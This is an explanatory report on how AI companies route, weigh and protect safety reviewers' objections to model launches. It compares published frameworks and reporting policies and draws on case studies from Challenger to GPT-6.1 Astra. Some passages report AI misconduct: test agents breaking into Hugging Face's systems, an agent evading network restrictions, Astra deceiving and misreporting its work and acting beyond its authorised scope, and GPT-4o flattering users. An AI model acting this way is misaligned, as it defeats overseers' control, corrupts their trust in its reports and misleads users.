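# How AI developers can protect safety staff who object to a launch

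## How an AI launch is decided and where a safety objection can enter

Before release, companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer network. Safety reviewers run and interpret these tests, and their job includes judging whether a model is safe enough to launch. Executives decide whether to launch it, either by selling it to the public or by using it widely inside the company, and they usually also control the reviewers' pay and careers. A reviewer who thinks a launch should wait has to raise the objection with someone who can act on it, and wants to keep their job after doing so.

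The large developers publish safety frameworks that list dangerous capabilities, set a threshold for each, and describe the safeguards a model needs if it passes that threshold. The frameworks also describe, in varying detail, who decides whether to launch a model.

### From test results to release

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. A model past High needs safeguards before release, and a model past Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI applied this process to Astra, a model it tested in the summer of 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company determined that Astra might be past Critical in cybersecurity. After more evaluations, OpenAI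 confirmed the finding on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, giving a model that rating for the first time.

Test scores alone do not settle whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, explains that some evaluations can help rule a threshold out, but that passing them does not prove a model has reached it. The finding therefore also "reflects a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and two competent reviewers can disagree about the same results.

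The findings go to an internal review group that advises the executives. At OpenAI this is the Safety Advisory Group, whose members are leaders from several parts of the company. OpenAI says the group may recommend deployment or request further evaluation or stronger protections. OpenAI does not mention outright refusal, though a demand for more evaluation can block a launch temporarily. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then approves or rejects the recommendation.

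The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership's launch decisions. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had addressed its safety concerns. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows OpenAI's change of corporate form, reports that the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change on condition that directors consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, in safety and security decisions. That condition should help a safety objection, but only if the objection reaches the board.

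### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's framework is its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Anthropic (2026) lists version 3.3, in force since 26 May, as the latest. The 2025 version, which the company has since rewritten, committed Anthropic to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer, to whom staff could anonymously report breaches of the policy. Under that version, the chief executive and the officer together made the final decision on a launch and then informed the board.

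The February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy added Risk Reports, in which the company estimates the risk from all its deployed models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) explains that the rewrite also requires approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust when Anthropic goes ahead partly on an argument from marginal risk, meaning that its model adds little danger to what competitors' models already pose. The Trust is a separate body that elects part of Anthropic's board. Since April 2026 it can also request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic must brief it regularly. The Trust could use these powers to support a sceptical reviewer at Anthropic, provided it learns of the reviewer's doubts.

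Google DeepMind has several bodies with overlapping work. According to Google (2026), a Launch Review forum approves model releases, and a council on artificial general intelligence includes senior managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page also lists a Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal review group led by its chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, and a vice-president, Helen King.

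Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, a model that has reached one of the listed capability levels is released only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. The section on governance is one paragraph long and names no body. A commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes that section as "thin". Staff presumably have internal documents that identify the responsible body, but a junior reviewer could not learn from the public section whom to write to with an objection.

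### What OpenAI changed after August 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The following month, OpenAI promised to "evolve" its Preparedness Framework. It immediately paused one kind of training for two weeks, isolated its research systems more strictly and extended its monitoring of models in training.

Under one of OpenAI's new rules, the monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Working staff can therefore order a pause while the alarm is still in doubt. OpenAI did not announce a similar rule for launches in that post.

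The promised rewrite has been slower. OpenAI still judged Astra under the existing framework on 1 September. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue a frontier training run, and added that the company was still working on a framework to codify the practice. By 18 November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI was requiring a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and again before it could move from internal use to the public. No replacement for version 2 seems to have followed by late November, so the chain from Safety Advisory Group to leadership to board committee still stands. However, the November post says that OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Group, and it is unclear who chooses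 which ones.

*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Whoever is right, reporting lines matter because a reviewer in a product group may answer to the person who wants the launch, while a reviewer in a separate safety team has a manager whose job is safety.

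### Where an objection can get lost

It is fairly easy to find places in the frameworks where an objection could weaken as it moves up to decision-makers, but the frameworks aren't evidence that this happens.

Some objections have no set place in the launch process. OpenAI regards harmful manipulation as a risk that monitoring after release may handle better than testing before it, so a reviewer who believes a chatbot manipulates its users has no firm threshold to cite before launch. Google DeepMind reassesses a later version of a model only if staff judge that it has changed enough to undermine the earlier assessment, so someone worried about a supposedly minor update must first convince them that it is not minor.

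Then there is the summary. An evaluator writes: "We had four days and weak tools, and could not rule out that the model can do this." A manager with eleven such findings to report writes: "No evidence that the model can do this." Both sentences are true. The executive reads the second, and nobody has lied or suppressed anything. (The example is invented, but anyone who has worked under a manager will recognise the step.)

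A finding can also reach executives intact and have little effect, because the reviewer assesses whether the model is dangerous, while the executives decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind's staff may take into account what other companies' models can already do, and the company wants safeguards in proportion to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation". These considerations are reasonable, but they mean that a reviewer can be right about the danger and still be overruled, without being told which consideration decided the outcome.

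The launch schedule also puts the objector at a disadvantage. OpenAI cited more frequent releases as a reason for version 2, and responded with automated evaluations that keep up with the pace, plus occasional deeper investigations. An objection that needs a deeper investigation moves more slowly than the launch. If the review group asks for more testing but the launch date doesn't change, customers will be using the model before the objection is resolved.

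Leadership sees whatever the review group passes on, and the board committee depends heavily on what leadership shows it. The most promising place for a dissenting view is the written justification OpenAI prepares for each risk it accepts. This document must list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, which is close to a requirement to include the best argument against the launch. But its purpose is to explain why the risk is acceptable, and the person who disagrees probably isn't drafting it.

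### Three routes for an objection

Reviewers ordinarily object by giving advice, such as a finding in a report, a comment in a review meeting, or a recommendation to wait. This route carries the least personal risk because giving advice is their job, and it is also where the losses described above occur.

Escalation means taking the concern past one's manager to someone with more authority. This can be done informally, such as by emailing the chief executive, or through an internal channel that company policy sets up for raising concerns outside the normal chain of command. One example is the channel under the reporting policy that Anthropic revised in February 2026. These channels often deal with breaches of the rules, so they are harder to use for a reviewer who thinks the model is dangerous even though everyone followed the framework.

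Disclosure means taking the concern outside the company, to a regulator, a legislator, a journalist or the public. Only some disclosures are protected, meaning that the law forbids the employer to punish the person who made them. Protection depends on which statute applies, what the disclosure is about and who receives it.

Raising a concern with an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with access to a company's staff and systems, falls between escalation and disclosure. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations that do this work on 16 November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reproduces the terms published by one of them, Apollo Research. Apollo cannot publish information that rests on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so.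 Employees can therefore talk to an embedded evaluator, but the public may never learn what they said.

### What a reviewer stands to lose

Most private-sector employees in the United States work at will. The employer can dismiss them at any time, for any reason or none, unless the law forbids the particular reason, and they can leave just as freely. A company that wants to be rid of a troublesome reviewer does not need to prove poor performance. It need not give a reason at all, which makes it hard for the reviewer to show that the objection was the real one. (Google DeepMind's London staff are better placed, since British employers must have a fair reason to dismiss someone who has served a qualifying period.)

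A dismissed employee loses more than a salary, because AI companies pay much of their compensation in shares or share units that vest, meaning that the employee comes to own them in stages. On a common four-year schedule, a quarter of the grant vests at the end of the first year and the rest vests in monthly or quarterly portions. A reviewer with a $2 million grant who loses the job after eighteen months keeps $750,000 and forfeits $1.25 million in unvested equity. If the share price has tripled in the meantime, the forfeited equity is worth $3.75 million. She can work this out before the launch meeting, so the potential loss can discourage her from objecting even if nobody threatens her.

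A safety employee who leaves the company can still be bound by two kinds of promise. A confidentiality agreement forbids her to reveal the employer's private information, such as an unpublished test result. A non-disparagement clause forbids her to criticise the employer, even with information that is already public. She could break this clause without breaching confidentiality if she wrote that the launch was reckless and cited only the company's own published report. Companies need confidentiality because model weights and security flaws are dangerous in the wrong hands. A non-disparagement clause is much harder to justify on safety grounds.

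### Four views and where they part

People who want reviewers to have a fair hearing disagree about what that takes. Four positions cover most of the ground:

- Leaders who answer for the whole company should decide, and staff need internal channels good enough that every serious concern reaches those leaders.
- Reviewers should be independent of the executives who want the launch, and should have a right of formal dissent, a written objection that a named senior person must answer in writing.
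- The law should protect staff who warn outsiders, because a company can ignore any channel that it controls.
- Companies should put the dissenter's pay and equity out of reach, since few people will use any right that may cost them a fortune.

A company could adopt all four at once, and people mostly disagree about which of them is most effective. The answer depends partly on how often internal reports change decisions. If they often do, good channels may be enough, but if they rarely do, the case for outside disclosure is much stronger. People also disagree about how much force an objection should have. It could count only as advice, trigger a hold that stops the launch until the company has heard the objection, or work as a veto that stops the launch until the objector withdraws it. Finally, people disagree about whether anyone can tell retaliation, which is harm done to someone for raising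 a concern, from ordinary enforcement of confidentiality when a company fires a reviewer who both objected to a launch and shared a document.

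## Launches that went ahead over an internal warning

Finding out whether objections get lost requires looking at particular launches. The most detailed accounts come from outside AI, because official investigators questioned the people involved after a fatal accident. For AI launches, the sources are mostly press reports and the companies' own explanations, which are less detailed and usually come from someone who has taken a side in the dispute.

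### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. The presidential commission that investigated, known as the Rogers Commission, found that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against the launch the night before. The NASA officials who decided to launch never heard about that advice.

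NASA reviewed each flight at four levels. Thiokol and the other contractors were at the lowest level, followed by project managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, then Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, and finally Jesse Moore, the head of space flight. A Thiokol engineer's warning therefore had to pass through Marshall to reach anyone who could stop the launch.

Warnings had been stalling there for months. After O-ring damage on a 1985 flight, Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it six times in a row. Neither Aldrich nor Moore knew about the constraint or the waivers. In October, Thiokol manager Robert Ebeling began a report with "HELP!" and complained that the seal team faced constant delays. He came to think Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it had fixed the problem. When the Presidential Commission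 asked whether he had voiced this concern, he replied, "Unfortunately, not to the right people." In December, Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although it was unsolved. The engineer who wrote the request said Marshall had wanted old items closed. Staff then marked the problem as closed, by mistake according to Mulloy, and it did not come up in the reviews for Challenger's last flight.

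On 27 January the forecast for the launch site was in the low twenties Fahrenheit (around −6°C). By that evening Thiokol's engineers had agreed to recommend against launching with the O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Their vice-president, Robert Lund, presented the recommendation to Marshall by teleconference. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by it but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it, and that NASA might have to wait until April under such a rule.

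At that point Thiokol could effectively block the launch by continuing to object. Its managers asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Thompson walked up to the managers' end of the table and sketched the joint, but stopped when he saw that he wasn't getting through. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided among themselves and went back on the line to recommend launching. When a Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, nobody spoke. Boisjoly later testified that he had had his say and accepted management's right to take an engineer's input and then decide.

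The warning could still have reached Aldrich by another route. That afternoon a deputy at Marshall, Judson Lovingood, had recommended telling him, but Stanley Reinartz, the manager above Mulloy, decided against it. Around midnight Reinartz and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich. They discussed the booster recovery ships, which were struggling in high seas, but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy testified that the O-ring issue was a matter for his own level and had been resolved. At five in the morning they told Marshall's director, William Lucas, that some people at Thiokol had been worried about the cold and that everyone now agreed. They showed him the fax in which Thiokol recommended launching. Lucas had no formal part in the launch decision, and he told nobody above him.

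The managers had some technical basis for their decision. An earlier flight had suffered O-ring damage at 75°F, so cold was evidently not the only cause, and they expected a second O-ring to hold if the first one leaked. Boisjoly could not quantify his concern when Marshall asked him to. Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to prove that it was ready to fly, but that evening he and his colleagues were trying to prove that the motor would fail, and they could not. The Commission also concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their position "to accommodate a major customer".

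A better way to get objections to senior officials might have saved the crew. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that the decision-makers would have launched if they had known all the facts, and the launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that he would have waited for 53°F. Officials have every reason to say such things after an accident, so Hardy's statement before the launch that he would not overrule Thiokol is better evidence that the objection would have worked if Thiokol had stuck to it. A rule that Boisjoly's disagreement had to go to Aldrich in writing, whatever his own managers recommended, would have taken very little effort.

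### Titan

OceanGate, a company in Washington state, built a submersible with a carbon-fibre hull to take paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic. In January 2018 David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, sent an inspection report to the chief executive, Stockton Rush, and to the heads of engineering, operations and personnel. One of his concerns was that the viewport's manufacturer had certified it for a depth of 1,000 metres, but OceanGate intended to take it to 4,000. He also asked whether the company had tried every way to get the hull tested for hidden flaws.

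Rush met Lochridge on 19 January and dismissed him the same day. Aerossurance's *OceanGate Titan* quotes from a transcript of the meeting, in which Rush argued that there had to be "some confidence in senior management" and that not everyone at Boeing signs off on an aircraft's design. This is true of large companies in general, but it was a poor answer to Lochridge, who was in charge of marine operations and could hardly do that job without a view on whether the vessel was fit to dive.

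On 6 February, Lochridge then complained to the US workplace-safety agency, OSHA. Emails from the case file (OSHA, 2018) show that the investigator first had to find a law that covered Lochridge, and asked whether he had worked as a "seaman", which would bring him under the Seaman's Protection Act. OSHA opened an investigation under that act on 26 February and had notified the Coast Guard by 7 March. Lochridge also told the agency that OceanGate's director of personnel and finance had resigned over the same safety concerns and was willing to talk.

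Titan imploded in June 2023, killing Rush and four passengers. Coast Guard investigators reported in August 2025 that OSHA had not properly followed up the complaint. They thought better communication between the two agencies might have led OceanGate to comply with the regulations or abandon its Titanic dives, according to The Maritime Executive's *USCG Report on Titan Cites Glaring Failures Calling Incident Preventable*. They listed an ineffective whistleblower process among the factors behind the accident, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Scathing report finds Titan sub disaster was preventable*. They also found that OceanGate had used dismissals and threats of dismissal to discourage staff from raising safety concerns. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Rush would probably have faced criminal charges if he had lived.

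OceanGate also sued a whistleblower, as DredgeWire's *OceanGate Submersible Implosion Findings* (2025) notes. According to Whistleblower Network News, the company claimed that it had fired Lochridge for giving confidential information to OSHA in breach of his contract. But he complained to OSHA 18 days after his dismissal, so the order of events is wrong in either the company's argument or the published summary of it. AI companies have also cited confidentiality when dismissing safety staff.

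Lochridge was right about the broader problem, that OceanGate meant to carry passengers in a vessel nobody had adequately tested, but saying he predicted the implosion would oversimplify. The investigators blamed inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection, including the choice of carbon fibre for the hull. DW's *OceanGate's Titan sub implosion was preventable* mentions that Titan had an earlier hull, which a former engineering director compared to a high-school project.

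Lochridge's case is stronger evidence against relying on internal channels than Challenger is. The Challenger warning reached Marshall but not the officials just above it who decided to launch. At OceanGate, the decision-maker received Lochridge's warning and fired him, so no hotline or reporting form could have taken it any higher within the company. That left the regulators, who learned of the complaint in good time but did too little about it.

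### Bard

In December 2022, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google's leaders declared a "code red" and began to accept more risk with AI products. That month, Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, called a meeting of its responsible innovation group. She said the group might have to compromise to speed up the launch of Google's chatbot, Bard, according to HR Reporter's *Google workers question ethics of Bard chatbot*, which cites a Bloomberg investigation.

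Google asked employees to try Bard before it went public. Bloomberg's investigation, republished in Insurance Journal as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), drew on screenshots of their comments and on 18 current and former workers. One tester called the chatbot "a pathological liar". Another found that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and a third thought its scuba-diving tips would probably injure or kill someone. In February 2023 an employee wrote to an internal group that Bard was "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it. About 7,000 colleagues viewed the message, according to InsideHook, and many agreed.

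The complaint had 7,000 readers, but none of them was required to answer it. The formal objection was a risk evaluation by members of Gennai's own group, who concluded that Bard was not ready and could cause harm. Digital Trends reports that Gennai overruled it in March, and Google launched the chatbot that month. The reviewers' objection therefore got no further than the person who led their work. Gennai said that the decision was not hers alone, and a Google spokesperson said that the company was continuing to invest in the teams that apply its AI principles, 9to5Google reports.

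Gennai's reply matters because other senior people may have weighed the risks and chosen to go ahead. It then matters what they were shown. An executive who launches after reading a reviewer's evaluation has accepted the risk knowingly, but one who gets only the conclusion of the manager who overruled it is in Aldrich's position.

One employee said Google went ahead because the public might forgive a product's faults if the company called it an "experiment". This reasoning has some merit. A chatbot that carries a clear warning about its mistakes, and that its maker can correct at any time, does not pose the same risks as a crewed rocket, and no death or injury from Bard's flying or diving advice seems to have come to light. The evidence against Google is also weaker than in the two accidents, since most of it comes from people whom Bloomberg did not name and nobody cross-examined. Two employees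 told Bloomberg that ethics reviews at Google were almost entirely voluntary outside sensitive areas such as biometrics, according to Futurism's *AI ethics has taken a back seat*. If so, a team in a hurry could often avoid an unwelcome evaluation by not requesting one.

### GPT-4o in May 2024 and April 2025

OpenAI's GPT-4o drew two complaints, about a year apart. The first was about how little time OpenAI allowed for safety testing. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of the original model into about a week to meet its May launch date, and had planned the launch party before staff knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Nobody seems to have found a dangerous ability that the tests missed. But a reviewer who has only one week may not find the evidence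 that would justify a second, and then nobody raises an objection for the company to overrule.

The later complaint concerned an update to the same model. OpenAI finished rolling it out on 25 April 2025, and users soon found that ChatGPT had become sycophantic. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. A week later the company published a frank explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

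Before an update, OpenAI ran automated tests, safety evaluations and A/B tests, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company compares their reactions. Experienced staff also talked to the model, which OpenAI internally called "vibe checks". This time the automated tests looked good and users in the A/B tests liked the update, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and several were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

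OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update that had tested well with users and in evaluations because a few testers had a bad feeling about it. It launched the update, citing the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". The decision-makers knew of the testers' unease but gave it too little weight. Willison (2025) wrote that OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers' impressions.

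Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, is more sympathetic to the people who had to decide. Odd behaviour is common in models under development and hard to pin down, and a company may have hundreds of signals to check before a release. If any tester's vague discomfort could stop an update, OpenAI would ship very few. That is a fair description of the difficulty, but it overlooks what the A/B tests measured. People tend to like being agreed with, so a sycophantic model would be expected to do well with users, and the good result was almost no evidence that the testers were wrong. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training for this update, and later concluded that such feedback can favour agreeable answers.

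Boisjoly had been in a similar position. He knew something was wrong but could not quantify it, and his managers' data looked reassuring because of what they had left out. The consequences at OpenAI were much milder, and the company could undo them. By Sunday, two days after the rollout, staff could see the problem. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

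OpenAI also changed its rules. It promised to treat behaviour such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, and to block launches based on qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good. In principle, this gives a tester's judgement considerably more force. In practice, its effect depends on who decides whether a tester's concern is serious enough to block a launch, and OpenAI did not say in its post who that would be.

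### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests, the Wall Street Journal reported on the 28th. The company had planned to release the model in October as part of ChatGPT and its coding product Codex. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and carried on with tasks beyond its authorised scope without asking the user.

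Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained publicly that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what work it had done. It gave up less often on difficult tasks than before, but Jain described a trade-off between that persistence and keeping the model within its limits. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI planned to find out what had caused the decline while continuing to refine the underlying model.

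Three differences may help explain why this warning succeeded where the GPT-4o testers' unease had failed. First, the concern was backed by measurements. Jain told the Journal that the model had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, as The Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* reports, so the objection didn't rest on a feeling. Second, shelving the model was easier because OpenAI had begun releasing the earlier GPT-6 Astra that same month, and customers would still have a new model to use. Third, only days before, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent in training had got around its network restrictions, and had paused much of the work on its most capable models. The agent ran on a different model, as Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* points out, but releasing a model known to exceed its authority would have been hard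 to defend that week.

These explanations are outsiders' guesses. OpenAI has not described how the findings reached its executives or who made the final decision, and there is no public sign that a reviewer had to argue with a superior. The case is good evidence that bad safety results can stop a launch at a large AI company. We learn much less from it about objectors whose bosses disagree with them, which is the situation the protections are for.

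### Why these cases cannot show how often warnings fail

Four launches went ahead over some kind of warning and one did not, leaving out the 2024 tests, where the complaint was about time. These cases can't show how often companies ignore warnings, because launches like these become known when something goes wrong or somebody talks to a journalist, and neither is likely when a company heeds a warning. Warnings that were overruled and turned out to be mistaken are nearly as hard to find, because few people tell a journalist about a concern that proved unfounded.

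Public failures can badly mislead people about how often a company overrules its safety reviewers. Suppose that reviewers at each of two companies raise 100 objections in a year. Executives at company A accept 95 and overrule 5, while executives at company B accept 5 and overrule 95. At each company, one of the launches that went ahead over an objection ends in a public failure. Newspaper readers see one ignored warning at each company and can't tell that B overrules its reviewers 19 times as often as A. B may have had only one public failure because most of its reviewers' warnings were wrong, or because the damage from its other launches was too slow or scattered for anyone to trace.

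A real example of an overruled warning that proved harmless comes from the morning of the Challenger launch. Ice had formed on the launch tower overnight, and Rockwell, the company that built the orbiter, feared that pieces might strike the heat-resistant tiles. Its representatives told NASA's managers that they could not assure them that it was safe to fly. NASA's own engineers calculated that falling ice would miss the orbiter, and Aldrich, who did hear this warning, decided to proceed. The Commission thought his decision questionable, though it also found Rockwell's wording ambiguous and could not say that Rockwell had clearly opposed the launch. But it concluded that the ice had not caused the accident. If the O-rings had held, hardly anyone outside the programme would have heard of Rockwell's objection, and NASA would have looked right to set it aside. (The worry itself was sound enough: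 falling debris did fatally damage the shuttle Columbia in 2003.)

It is hard to tell whether a heeded warning was right, even when it becomes public. GPT-6.1 Astra might have harmed its users, or it might have been a slightly annoying product that OpenAI patched within a fortnight. Because OpenAI did not release it, no one can check, and a sceptic inside the company can go on believing that it lost a good launch because of the safety team.

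The O-ring data contain the same statistical trap. On the night before the launch, managers looked at the temperatures of earlier flights on which O-rings had suffered damage. There were seven, spread between 53°F and 75°F with no obvious pattern, which was why the engineers' argument about cold seemed weak. The managers had left out the flights without damage. When the Commission put those back in, the picture changed:

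| Temperature of the joint at launch | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference and the seven damaged flights had been randomly distributed among the 24, the chance that they would include all four of the coldest would have been about 1 in 300. The flight records already contained the evidence for Boisjoly's view, in the 17 flights on which nothing had gone wrong. The comparable missing data on safety objections at AI companies are the objections that executives accepted and those they overruled without consequence, which only the companies can count.

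## The case for internal channels with leaders deciding

AI companies mostly want safety objections to stay inside the company and senior leaders to decide what to do about them. Those leaders also write the rules, so the arrangement suits them, but there are good reasons for it too.

### Reasons to leave the decision with leaders

Reviewers often know only some of the facts that bear on a launch. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) says that resolving a safety concern can be "a high context endeavor". An evaluator who shows that a model will help with a dangerous task may not know that a filter will catch such requests after release, or that only a few vetted customers will get the model at first. She may also not know how it compares with the model it replaces. Suppose the current model complies with 4 in 100 dangerous requests and the new one with 1 in 100. Even if she is right that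 1 is too many, delaying the launch by a month would leave the public with the worse model for that month.

Most disagreements about a launch end when one side persuades the other. Staff often argue about how many attempts a model should get at a test, or whether a partial answer counts as a failure. If anyone who lost such an argument could turn it into a formal case, colleagues would start writing every email with a future investigator in mind, and evaluators would get fewer frank answers. James Ball, who is broadly sympathetic to whistleblowers, accepts in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that executives "rightly fear" making their companies unmanageable.

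Another argument for letting leaders decide is that they are more accountable for the outcome. If a model helps someone commit a serious crime, the chief executive will face the board, the regulators and the lawsuits. A reviewer with the last word would face much less of that, and would face no consequences for stopping a safe and useful product. The Challenger record fits this view. Aldrich heard the warning about ice and judged it well enough, since the ice did not cause the accident, but he never heard the warning about the O-rings. On this view, the right person at NASA was deciding, but the channel for getting warnings to him was bad.

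Taking a dispute outside the company can also do damage. To prove that a model can break into the software that runs a power grid, an evaluator may have to show the attack. When it announced its policy, OpenAI (2026) distinguished raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, and cited national security as a reason to keep forbidding the second, except where the law protects the disclosure. Companies can overstate this danger, because an objector can often describe a problem without the dangerous details. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports AI workers with safety concerns, runs a service called Third Opinion. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) explains that insiders can use it to ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information.

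Finally, most people raise a problem with their employer first, whatever the law allows. AIWI's *AI Companies*, an open call to the industry, cites 2021 figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, which pays rewards for useful reports of wrongdoing. Three quarters of the people it rewarded had first tried to resolve the problem inside their organisation. The true share is probably higher, because people whose employer fixed the problem had no reason to go to the SEC. A company that improves its internal channel therefore improves the one that most objectors will use.

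### OpenAI's two tracks

OpenAI first published a reporting policy in October 2024. It was three pages long. The version that replaced it on 12 January 2026 is 13 pages long and has separate procedures for misconduct and for AI safety concerns.

Misconduct means breaking the law or company policy, or creating a health and safety risk at work. Staff can report it to a manager, HR, Legal, Compliance or the security investigators, or use the Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports. OpenAI then promises roughly the following:

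1. It aims to acknowledge the report within two business days.
2. After checking for conflicts of interest, it gives any credible allegation to an investigation team. If the matter is serious, it may also tell the board's Audit Committee.
3. The investigator collects documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy.
4. The investigator discusses the findings with HR and others who need to know, then agrees the outcome and any discipline with the appropriate manager.
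5. The person who reported gets an update within 30 days, barring unusual circumstances, and hears when the case has closed.
6. For some kinds of case, including retaliation and harassment, OpenAI may get in touch again 30 to 45 days after closing to ask whether anyone has retaliated.

OpenAI defines an AI safety concern broadly, as any good-faith concern that its technology could harm customers, other people or society, even if nobody has broken a rule. Its examples include unsafe outputs, weak safeguards, and gaps in red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) or in the launch process. The company prefers staff to start with ordinary discussion, but they can go to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time.

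Compliance consults people who know the subject and checks whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision with enough information. If it is satisfied, it can conclude that this is a business or policy decision with the proper people involved, and take no further action. Otherwise it can take the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. It tells the person who raised the concern when the review is over.

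OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation. It does not promise to interview anyone or collect documents, and nobody has to rule on whether the objector was right. None of the deadlines applies either, so a reviewer who warns that next week's model is dangerous has no date by which to expect a response, whereas someone reporting a colleague's expense fraud can expect an acknowledgement within two days.

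The boundary between the two tracks is odd. OpenAI counts an *intentional* violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct, but it lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, without mentioning intent, among its examples of safety concerns. A team that knowingly skips a required test should therefore face an investigation, while a team that forgets it may get only the lighter review, even though the model is equally untested. A reviewer on another team usually can't tell which happened. She would do better to report it as possible misconduct, since OpenAI invites such reports from people who are unsure.

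OpenAI forbids retaliation on both tracks. A person is protected if they reasonably believe that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention, even if they turn out to be wrong. The definition of retaliation is fairly broad and covers subtle treatment such as isolating someone. But it excludes "honest feedback or performance management", and a manager who wanted to punish an objector would presumably describe the punishment that way.

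Staff may go to a government agency without telling OpenAI first, but OpenAI lists unauthorised disclosure, including leaks to the media, as misconduct. If a reviewer raised a concern with Compliance and then talked to a newspaper, the same department could investigate her.

### Anthropic's narrower channel

Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy in December 2025. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), it was the first AI company to do so without pressure from a regulator or a scandal. The policy covers only suspected noncompliance with the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic has not published its policies on breaches of the law and other misconduct.

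In that version, staff could report anonymously through NAVEX, a commercial reporting service, and the reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan. This was awkward because the officer at that time shared the final say on launches with the chief executive, so a reviewer who thought a launch had breached the policy would be reporting it to one of the two people who had approved it. Reports about the officer's own conduct went to Anthropic's president instead. The officer was to update the board regularly on substantial cases and overall trends, so the board would normally hear about a report from the person who had handled it.

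Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026. It described the changes in a survey for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, grades AI companies. The revision added reporting channels, aligned the policy with version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.4 took effect on 8 July), and gave staff a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The informal route is useful because someone unsure whether a rule applies may be reluctant to file a report that names colleagues.

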